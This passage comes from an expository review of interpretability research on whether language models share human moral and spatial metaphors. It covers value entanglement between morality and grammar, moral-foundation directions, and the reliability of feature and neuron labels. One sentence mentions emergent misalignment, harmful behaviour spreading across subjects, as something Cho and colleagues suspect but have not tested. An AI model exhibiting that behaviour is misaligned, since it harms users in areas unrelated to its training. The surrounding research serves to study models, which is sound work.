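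Steering experiments need the same care. Researchers could take one direction from sentences about mould, sewage and rotten meat that mention no one to condemn, and another from sentences about cold and pain, then compare how much each makes a model condemn a man who takes bribes. To test for metaphor, they would also take a direction from sentences about fraud and betrayal and check whether it makes the model rate a towel as dirtier. If the model has inherited the stain metaphor, the filth direction should affect its judgements of the bribe more than the betrayal direction affects its judgements of the towel.

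No one seems to have tested cleansing in a model, although it would distinguish the metaphor from the emotion better than more experiments on disgust. After reading about the blocked drain, the model could read either that you then took a shower or that you ate a good lunch, two events that people had rated as equally pleasant. Either event might soften the model's judgements by improving the mood of the story. If the model treats wrongdoing as a stain, the shower should soften them more, especially when the question is how guilty you should still feel about a lie you told that morning.

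## Morality: whether "good" is one scale in models

English speakers talk about good deeds, good grammar and good value, and easily tell these meanings apart. This makes "good" a useful contrast with words like "dirty". A model that links filth with wrongdoing may have learned the link from people who also make it. If a model confuses good deeds with good grammar, it probably didn't learn that from people, and the shared word is a more likely cause.

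In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether more than 30 models confuse moral value with grammatical correctness or price. They wrote four versions of each of 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, with grammatical errors increasing from none to four or more. The worst version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." A second set of 68 sentences used correct grammar but varied the price of a background object. In the kidney story, the nurse wears a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe in another.

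One group of people rated how moral the actions in the first set were, and another rated how grammatical the sentences were. The correlation between their ratings was 0.05, so people judged a sentence's grammar almost independently of how moral the action was. The models also rated the sentences on one scale at a time, but many of them gave moral and grammatical ratings that were clearly related. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46.

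That model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water projects, while people gave it only 4.95. Cho and colleagues describe this second sentence as perfectly grammatical, but they also list "saving" as an error.

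The table shows how closely each model's grammar ratings followed people's grammar and moral ratings, and how closely its price ratings followed shop prices and its own moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings: people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: people's moral ratings | Price ratings: shop prices | Price ratings: own moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
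| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Recent closed models, whose weights are not public, did not show the grammar effect. But GPT-3.5, which is also closed, had the largest effect of all, and some open models, such as Qwen3 32B, had none, so being closed doesn't explain the difference. The pattern is also partly mathematical, because a model that rates grammar very accurately must show little moral influence. People's moral and grammar ratings are almost unrelated, so if a model's grammar ratings correlate with people's at 0.98, they can't correlate with people's moral ratings above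 about 0.25.

The price results are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with shop prices rather than with people's ratings of the sentences for economic value, so nobody knows whether people would have kept price and morality separate. The question was also ambiguous because the models rated whole sentences, and a donated kidney is arguably worth more than the watch on the nurse's wrist. When the prompt explained that economic value meant the object's market price, only 5 of the 19 affected models still showed a significant correlation. Defining grammaticality helped less, and the grammar effect remained in 6 of 11 models.

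Reasoning step by step before answering removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and the price effect in 15 of the 19. The confusion therefore seems to affect quick judgements more than considered ones.

### Wrong or merely unpleasant?

Terrible deeds are unpleasant to read about, so a model might give low scores to anything unpleasant. To check this, Cho and colleagues wrote sentences about morally neutral events, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard, and added the same range of errors. In the 11 models with the grammar effect, pleasantness correlated with grammar ratings at 0.18 on average, versus 0.37 for morality. The correlation with pleasantness was significant only in Gemma 3 4B.

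Cho and colleagues conclude that the grammar effect comes from moral content, not pleasantness. Moral content does seem to contribute, but pleasantness may too, since its correlations were positive in all 11 models and on average about half as large as those for morality. Pleasantness probably matters more for price. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated with pleasantness at 0.85, which was higher than their correlation with morality.

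A second control separated morality from pleasantness within the same stories. In one version, a market trader has a miserable morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid. In another, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the old man's money. Morality correlated with Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings at 0.38, and at 0.30 after adjusting for pleasantness. This is better evidence that morality has an effect separate from pleasantness. However, it comes from one model, and the good deeds were still more pleasant on the whole.

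Another possibility is that models give low scores to unusual text, since both atrocities and broken sentences are rare. Cho and colleagues measured how predictable each sentence was to Qwen2.5 7B. After they adjusted for predictability, the correlation between the model's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49.

### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations for each kind of value by subtracting averages. For morality, they subtracted the average activations for 48 sentences about bad actions from the average for 48 sentences about good ones. The bad actions included setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami, and the good ones included smuggling clean water into a war zone. For grammar, they contrasted sentences like "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store", and for price, they contrasted items such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic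 Easter egg.

In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, where the relationship was strongest, the positions of the 68 sentences along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Morality affected a sentence's position along the grammar direction, but grammatical errors had no significant effect on its position along the moral direction. Morality also affected the models' grammar ratings, but in nearly every model, moral ratings were as independent of grammar as people's were.

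The geometry for price was less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and price positions correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 and at −0.80 in layer 17. The model rated objects as more expensive when they appeared beside good deeds, the opposite of what layer 17 alone would suggest.

Cho and colleagues then reversed the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Reversing it in the middle layers made both kinds of rating more accurate. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and shop prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information was therefore interfering with the other judgements, and the similarity between the directions is not a coincidence.

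Reversing the direction may have helped because the model also stores moral information elsewhere, so the reversed part cancels the rest. Suppose a model's grammar rating is g + βm, where g is how grammatical the sentence is, m is how moral the action is and β is the size of the bias. Reversing all the moral information would give g − βm, which is just as biased the other way. Two other results support the idea that the reversal was only partial. Removing the direction without reversing it had no reliable effect, and after the reversal Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings of a separate set of scenarios still correlated with people's at 0.68, down from 0.92. A complete reversal would have made that correlation negative.

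Reversing the grammar direction changed moral ratings less than reversing the moral direction changed grammar ratings. This comparison is informative because reversing the grammar direction did change grammar ratings. Reversing the price direction did not change even price ratings, so we can learn little from its lack of effect on moral ratings.

### A link that people don't have

The grammar results meet a weak form of the standard for causal use, since changing the model's representation of one domain changes its answers about another. But they don't fit the pattern that bodily metaphor predicts, in which a physical domain such as dirt or height influences an abstract one such as morality. Neither grammar nor morality is physical, so an asymmetry between two domains can evidently arise without bodily metaphor.

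Cai and Connell's explanation may fit better. They proposed that when people judge space and time, the less precise perception gets distorted. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings matched people's at 0.97 and its grammar ratings at only 0.72, so we would expect morality to distort grammar. Cho and colleagues similarly suggest that training emphasizes moral judgement more heavily.

They also suggest that the word "good" helps cause the confusion, because a model trained on the word in so many contexts may learn an overlapping representation for all of them. Further training could strengthen the overlap by rewarding both decent and well-written answers. It can't be the whole cause, because the overlap already appeared in the activations of models that had only learned to predict text, but it can change the overlap considerably. In one Mistral model, the correlations before and after this training differed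 by more than 1, so they must have had opposite signs.

Nobody has tested whether the word "good" itself contributes to the overlap between different kinds of good. Researchers could train small models on text that uses a different word for each kind and see whether the overlap shrinks. Cho and colleagues also suspect that such overlaps explain emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from one subject to others, but they have not yet tested this.

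People have a general sense of good and bad that affects how they rate single words on many scales. Kozlowski and colleagues found a very similar structure in language models. People can set this sense aside when asked about grammar, but some models apparently can't unless they reason first. These models have extended a human association to a judgement where people don't use it.

### Whether virtue is high

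Lakoff and Johnson also describe virtue as up, as in "high principles" and "stooping to bribery". There seems to be no published test of whether model activations or word embeddings place good deeds higher than bad ones. The nearest study, *Identifying Metaphoric Antonyms in a Corpus Analysis of Finance Articles* (2012), examined opposites among verbs of rising and falling in financial news, and suggested that "good is up" underlies them. But a rising share price is also a larger number, so "more is up" would explain the same pairs, and what is good for investors need not be morally good.

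As a control, Cho and colleagues checked whether their value directions also tracked the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather, and found no significant correlations. None of the three models tested reliably placed Florida above Alaska on the moral scale, as a model might if it used the same representation for heat and kindness. Reversing the value directions also didn't change the models' ratings of these physical qualities. However, the study didn't test the influence that metaphor theory mainly predicts, which runs from temperature or size to morality.

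A test of height would have to separate virtue from power, because English describes both as high. A cruel king has high rank and low morals, while a beggar who returns a lost purse has low rank and high morals. If a direction taken from sentences about rooftops and wells places the beggar above the king, the model is using height for virtue. If the direction places the king higher, the model may only be using height for status.

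### Purity among other kinds of wrong

Morality may also be more than one scale. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported that a single direction in BERT, an older language model, captured how acceptable an action was. More recent work looks for several directions, using Moral Foundations Theory, the theory that people have separate concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions add liberty. Sanctity covers purity and degradation, so it is closest to the metaphor of wrongdoing as a stain.

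*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found separable directions for the first five concerns in 14 models, and steering along them shifted the models' moral judgements in predictable ways. But some of the directions came from contrasting one concern with the others, which cancels whatever the concerns share. This method can show that sanctity differs from care, but it can't measure how much they have in common.

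*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead contrasted each moral sentence with a matched neutral one, which preserves whatever the moral concerns share. The study trained a probe for each of the six concerns on three open models from the OLMo family. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral directions, including tense, topic and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. The moral concerns therefore have something in common but are mostly distinct. They might share emotion rather than morality, since the study did not compare them with emotional but morally neutral topics.

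Sanctity grouped most often with care, in 10 of the model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. A simpler explanation is word statistics. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) found that tweets about care and tweets about purity often contained the word "god", especially in messages about hurricane relief. The pairing is also loose. In layer 7, which Reblitz-Richardson presents as typical, sanctity was closer to authority (0.30) than to care (0.23).

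The same layer allows a rough check of the stain metaphor. If the model represented wrongdoing in general as impurity, the sanctity direction should be unusually close to all the others. The figures below show each direction's average similarity to the other five.

| Moral concern | Average similarity to the other five |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.29 |
| Liberty | 0.27 |
| Fairness | 0.26 |
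| Sanctity | 0.24 |
| Care | 0.23 |

Sanctity is near the bottom, so purity doesn't appear to be at the centre of this model's moral concepts. But the differences are small, and each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences. The sanctity sentences describe moral violations, so connecting them with the bodily source of the metaphor would require comparing the sanctity direction with one taken from sentences about physical dirt, such as muddy boots and unwashed dishes.

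## What this means for reading a model's concepts

Reblitz-Richardson knew what the sanctity direction was supposed to represent, because it came from sentences about sanctity. A sparse autoencoder's features start without labels, so someone has to decide what each one represents. Suppose someone labels a feature "containment" because it was active on passages about coins in purses and soup in pots. How much a person inspecting the model can learn from that label depends on how the model reasons.

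If the model represents categories as containers, people can use the label to predict what the feature will do in cases nobody has examined. The feature should be active when a sentence says that whales are mammals, and suppressing it should cause mistakes about whales as well as purses. If the model shares only people's vocabulary, the feature may just respond to words like "in" and "inside", and the label would then mislead people into expecting the feature to affect reasoning about whales.

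The model may also have a structure of its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for the circles on which GPT-J places numbers, but no everyday word describes this structure. The label "numbers" would be true but not very useful, and "number line" would suggest the wrong method.

### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the procedure. A program collects passages on which a feature is active, and a language model writes a label, which is a short description of what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The better the predictions, the higher the label's score. The procedure doesn't test how the feature affects the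 output of the model being studied.

Ronge and colleagues tested some of these labels in Llama 3.1 8B, including "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature with that label was active on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but also on camera exposure. When the researchers suppressed it, the model's advice on chemical experiments covered pouring chemicals instead of wearing protective glasses. The model also wrote less about exposure in a text about photography.

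The label contains a human metaphor. English speakers talk about ideas as if they reached a person from outside, as noise does, and the labelling model grouped ideas and noise together. The camera example suggests that the feature simply responds to the word "exposure", although light reaches film much as noise reaches an ear. The label alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that Llama understands influence in terms of physical exposure. A better test would use passages that describe exposure without the word, such as one about a man who worked beside a jet engine without earplugs.

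A clearer case is a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words like "casket". The model still represented what people lower at funerals and had lost only the word. A coffee feature in an earlier layer does fit its label. It responds to mentions of coffee in German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

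Labelling models may be especially likely to attribute human metaphors to features, because they learned from text full of such metaphors. If a feature is active on passages about jars, categories and secrets, "containment" is a natural label, since English uses the same words for all three. The scoring model has learned the same associations, so it will predict that the feature is active on other passages about categories. The label and the predictions could both seem right even if the feature responded only to the word "in".

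In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three researchers check the labels for 16,384 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers found that between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others were active on passages with no common pattern, so no label could have described them.

These percentages are rough because each researcher gave a final verdict on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues then built a more careful set of answers for 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those answers, the researchers' own verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The 233 features included many difficult ones, which partly explains the low scores. More worryingly, relying on the automatic label scores meant accepting 58% of the features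 with no common pattern as well explained.

Labels can also affect what people notice. One of the three researchers read the proposed explanations before the passages. For a feature whose explanations mentioned "missing", this researcher found few matches and rejected the explanations, then later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted". The researcher had similar reversals with two other features. The other two researchers, who read the passages first, had none.

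Poor labels can also make better explanations look wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a model's description of a feature didn't match the existing label. Poor labels caused 43.5% of these mismatches, and the model's mistakes caused 27%. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates labels without using example passages. It inserts a feature's direction into a model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. This could prevent some mistakes, but the descriptions still use ordinary language and its usual metaphors.

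### One feature or two senses?

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether autoencoders separate the senses of a word, such as the "space" astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the most active feature differed between two sentences that used the word in different senses. Features separated senses better in later layers of GPT-2 small, the model they mainly studied. Newer autoencoders, designed to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, did worse on this test than older ones.

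In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) found a single feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and another that merged three uses of "let". Levinson then trained a new autoencoder with a penalty on features that it could rebuild from a few shared components. The new autoencoder had separate features for these uses, and the average label score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

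Separating the senses of "too" is clearly an improvement, but separating those of "warm" could hide a metaphor. If a model uses temperature to represent friendliness, we might expect one feature to respond to both warm coffee and a warm welcome. Minegishi's test would count that as an error, and Levinson's penalty might split the feature. But a merged feature isn't good evidence of metaphor, because Levinson also found one that responded to both baked cookies and website cookies, which share little besides a name.

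The opposite problem also occurs. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the odd division was visible only when someone compared the two features. An autoencoder might similarly have separate features for containers and categories even if the model handled them together.

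Autoencoders do reduce the mixing of concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) examined the units in Gemma 2 2B that were most active for each of four parts of speech. About 38% were common to all four in the model itself, compared with about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features. A larger autoencoder reduced the overlap further, so the number of features a concept seems to have depends partly on the chosen size of the autoencoder.

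### The return to single neurons

Reading the model's own neurons would avoid that choice. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how active it is. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not natural units for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way around this problem.

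In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the problem had been exaggerated. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, often with minor related offshoots. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He adds that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing.

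Cammarata's example of an offshoot is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron could similarly start by detecting jars, extend to categories, and still count as having one main function. Someone who already knows the metaphor of categories as containers would find the extension reasonable and might not ask whether the neuron has the same function in both cases. We therefore can't use the 90% figure to estimate how many neurons represent metaphors.

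In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of neurons to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison for our purposes. If a neuron responded only to kitchen jars, the description "containment" would probably still do well, because random text rarely mentions containers of any kind. A harder test would compare passages about jars with passages about categories. More impressively, they also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

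Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has an automatic description that doesn't mention John, but it adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

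This neuron is a good example of sharing only vocabulary. Its effect is consistent, but the program and the evangelist have nothing relevant in common except a name. A neuron that added the word "warm" for both coffee and welcomes would look just as consistent. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with a tool called the J-lens. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the tool has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. It can therefore describe a concept only through existing tokens, even if no word fits it well.

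The new findings make neurons a serious alternative to autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, and detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. Researchers can therefore test a label directly on a part of the model.

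A model still has a great many parts to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly as good. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to explain one token. inneratom-ai has planned a test of Cammarata's 90% estimate but has not yet published it.

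*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, points out that the choice of text matters too. A label based on ordinary passages may fail in the unusual situations people most want to understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to explain whole models through their components and towards monitoring models and finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviour. For that work, a label is useful only if it holds in the case under investigation.

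### Concepts without a human name

If a model has concepts of its own, people may still be able to learn them. The best-known evidence comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on further positions. Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chess is also a favourable case because students can check their answers against AlphaZero's moves, whereas someone trying to learn a language model's concept of sympathy would have no equivalent way to check.

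With language models, we can instead invent words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines need new words for concepts they don't share, and suggest that these would also reduce confirmation bias. Someone who called a feature "dax" instead of "containment" would have to find out what it does, because "dax" has no associations with purses or boxes.

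In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the answer, they replaced the new word in a prompt with the model's description and looked at whether it had the same effect.

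Some descriptions work on the model but make little sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts a case in which researchers had trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for it. Asking for "a lack answer" made the model's answers much shorter, though English speakers wouldn't expect it to. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

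The "lack" example is a reason to test a label by its effects, since neither the model's explanation nor a person's sense of what sounds right is reliable. It's weaker evidence that models have unfamiliar concepts, because the researchers chose a familiar concept, a short answer, and only the synonym for it was strange.

### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

If all models developed the same concepts, people would only have to learn them once. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model learns from text and another from images, because both learn about the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

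Ronge and colleagues draw on a distinction from Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review between two versions of this idea. In the strong version, all models must arrive at the same basic building blocks. In the weak version, models become similar when their tasks, training data and designs are similar. Some of Meng's results fit either version. A system trained to describe one model's features can describe another's with a small additional component, so the two models must have much in common.

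But models could resemble each other because they learned from similar text. Karkada and colleagues showed that word counts are enough to produce a circle of months, so two models could both have the circle even if they learned about the seasons only through language. Models that resemble each other may also differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, models from several companies listed much the same properties for abstract words, while people listed quite different ones.

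Models can also use similar representations differently. Llama and Mistral had equally consistent scales for numbers, but only Llama could compare two numbers written in digits. Moral value distorted grammar ratings in only some models. A label that has been checked in one model should therefore be tested again in the next, even if the geometry looks the same.

### When "direction" and "depth" mislead

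Researchers also use spatial metaphors to describe models, such as directions in activation space, nearby concepts and deep layers. The mathematics doesn't depend on these metaphors. A vector space is any collection of things that can be added together and multiplied by numbers according to certain rules, and lists of activations qualify. But the metaphors encourage people to expect things that the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

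Pushing a model's activations further in one direction doesn't always produce more of the same concept. Researchers tend to expect that it will, just as someone who keeps walking north gets further north. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a direction that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third.

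Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they may be unusual, and he accepts that some directions may behave as people expect. Still, a steering experiment at one strength doesn't show what a direction does at another. This is a problem for anyone who increases the strength until the output changes and then names the direction after the change.

Distance is also misleading in thousands of dimensions. In a room, the average position of a crowd is usually close to somebody. Now take 48 random vectors of length 1, the number of good deeds that Cho and colleagues averaged, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They are almost at right angles to one another, so the length of their average m is about

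|m| = √(48 × 1/48²) = 1/√48 ≈ 0.14,

and the distance from m to each vector is about

√(1 − 1/48) ≈ 0.99.

The average of many random high-dimensional vectors is almost as far from each of them as the origin is. Real activations have more in common, so their average is closer to them, but it may still be unlike any activation the model produces when it reads a sentence. Directions based on averages can still be useful, as the steering experiments show, but they aren't typical examples of a concept.

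"Depth" can also mislead, because English speakers call important ideas deep, while a layer's depth refers only to how late it comes in the model. Minegishi and colleagues found that later layers separated word senses better, but Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in late ones. A late layer may distinguish two meanings clearly when it is too late to change what the model does with them.

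### Testing a feature called "containment"

Nobody seems to have published a full test of a containment feature, but Ronge and colleagues provide a template. Following the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, they say that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if changing it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

This gives three predictions for a feature labelled "containment". The feature should respond to physical containment even when the sentence has no word such as "in". If the model represents categories as containers, it should also respond to sentences about categories. Suppressing the feature should then impair reasoning about both physical containment and categories.

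Testing the first two predictions requires sentences that distinguish a feature for the human metaphor from other kinds of feature. A feature might instead respond to the words themselves, or represent any relation that forms a chain, such as "inside" or "taller than". The table shows when each kind of feature should be active.

| Text | Containers and categories | Words such as "in" | Any relation that chains |
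|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the purse, and the purse is in the drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The purse holds the coin, and the drawer holds the purse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take a coat in case it rains | No | Yes | No |
| Whales are mammals, and mammals are animals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal | No | No | Yes |

A labelling model would start from a sentence like the first, which can't distinguish the three. The last sentence matters most for metaphor, because a feature that responded to Ann and Ben would represent something more abstract than containment. Even a feature that responded to the right sentences might represent something that tends to accompany containment, just as the feature that followed people's ratings for time actually concerned advantages and setbacks.

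Researchers should choose the feature with one set of sentences and test it with another. If they used 100 sentences to search 32,768 features that had nothing to do with containment, the best one would still correlate with it at about 0.4 by chance, assuming the features vary independently. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) shows how to correct for such a search. In a very small model, 129 of 512 features passed a test for a connection with whether a film review was positive or negative. The method aims to keep false discoveries to about 10% of the features that pass.

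The third prediction requires steering. The researchers would suppress the feature while the model answered questions like these, with longer chains if it found them too easy:

- A key is in a tin, and the tin is in a suitcase that someone takes to Rome. Is the key in Rome?
- All daxes are wugs, and all wugs are feps. Is every dax a fep?
- Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. Is Ann taller than Cal?
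- Someone tips over a tightly closed jar of honey. Does the honey spill?

If the feature represents containment and the model also uses it for categories, its answers about the key and the daxes should get worse, but its answers about Ann should not. Its answers about the honey might also get worse, since they depend on the container having a solid boundary. If the feature represents chains in general, the answers about Ann should also get worse, but those about the honey should not change. If it represents only words, the model might avoid "in" but still answer correctly, just as Llama avoided "coffin" but still answered correctly about what people lower at a funeral.

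The researchers should repeat this at several strengths, given Hewitt's findings, and suppress unrelated features for comparison. Even a clear result would show only that containers and categories share a feature. To show that one is the source of the other, they would also have to compare how strong the influence is in each direction, as in the other tests of causal use.

A wrong label can still predict most of the results in this test. If suppressing the feature worsens the answers about the key, the daxes and Ann, the label "containment" correctly predicts two of the three results. "Relations that chain" is harder to picture, but it predicts all three.
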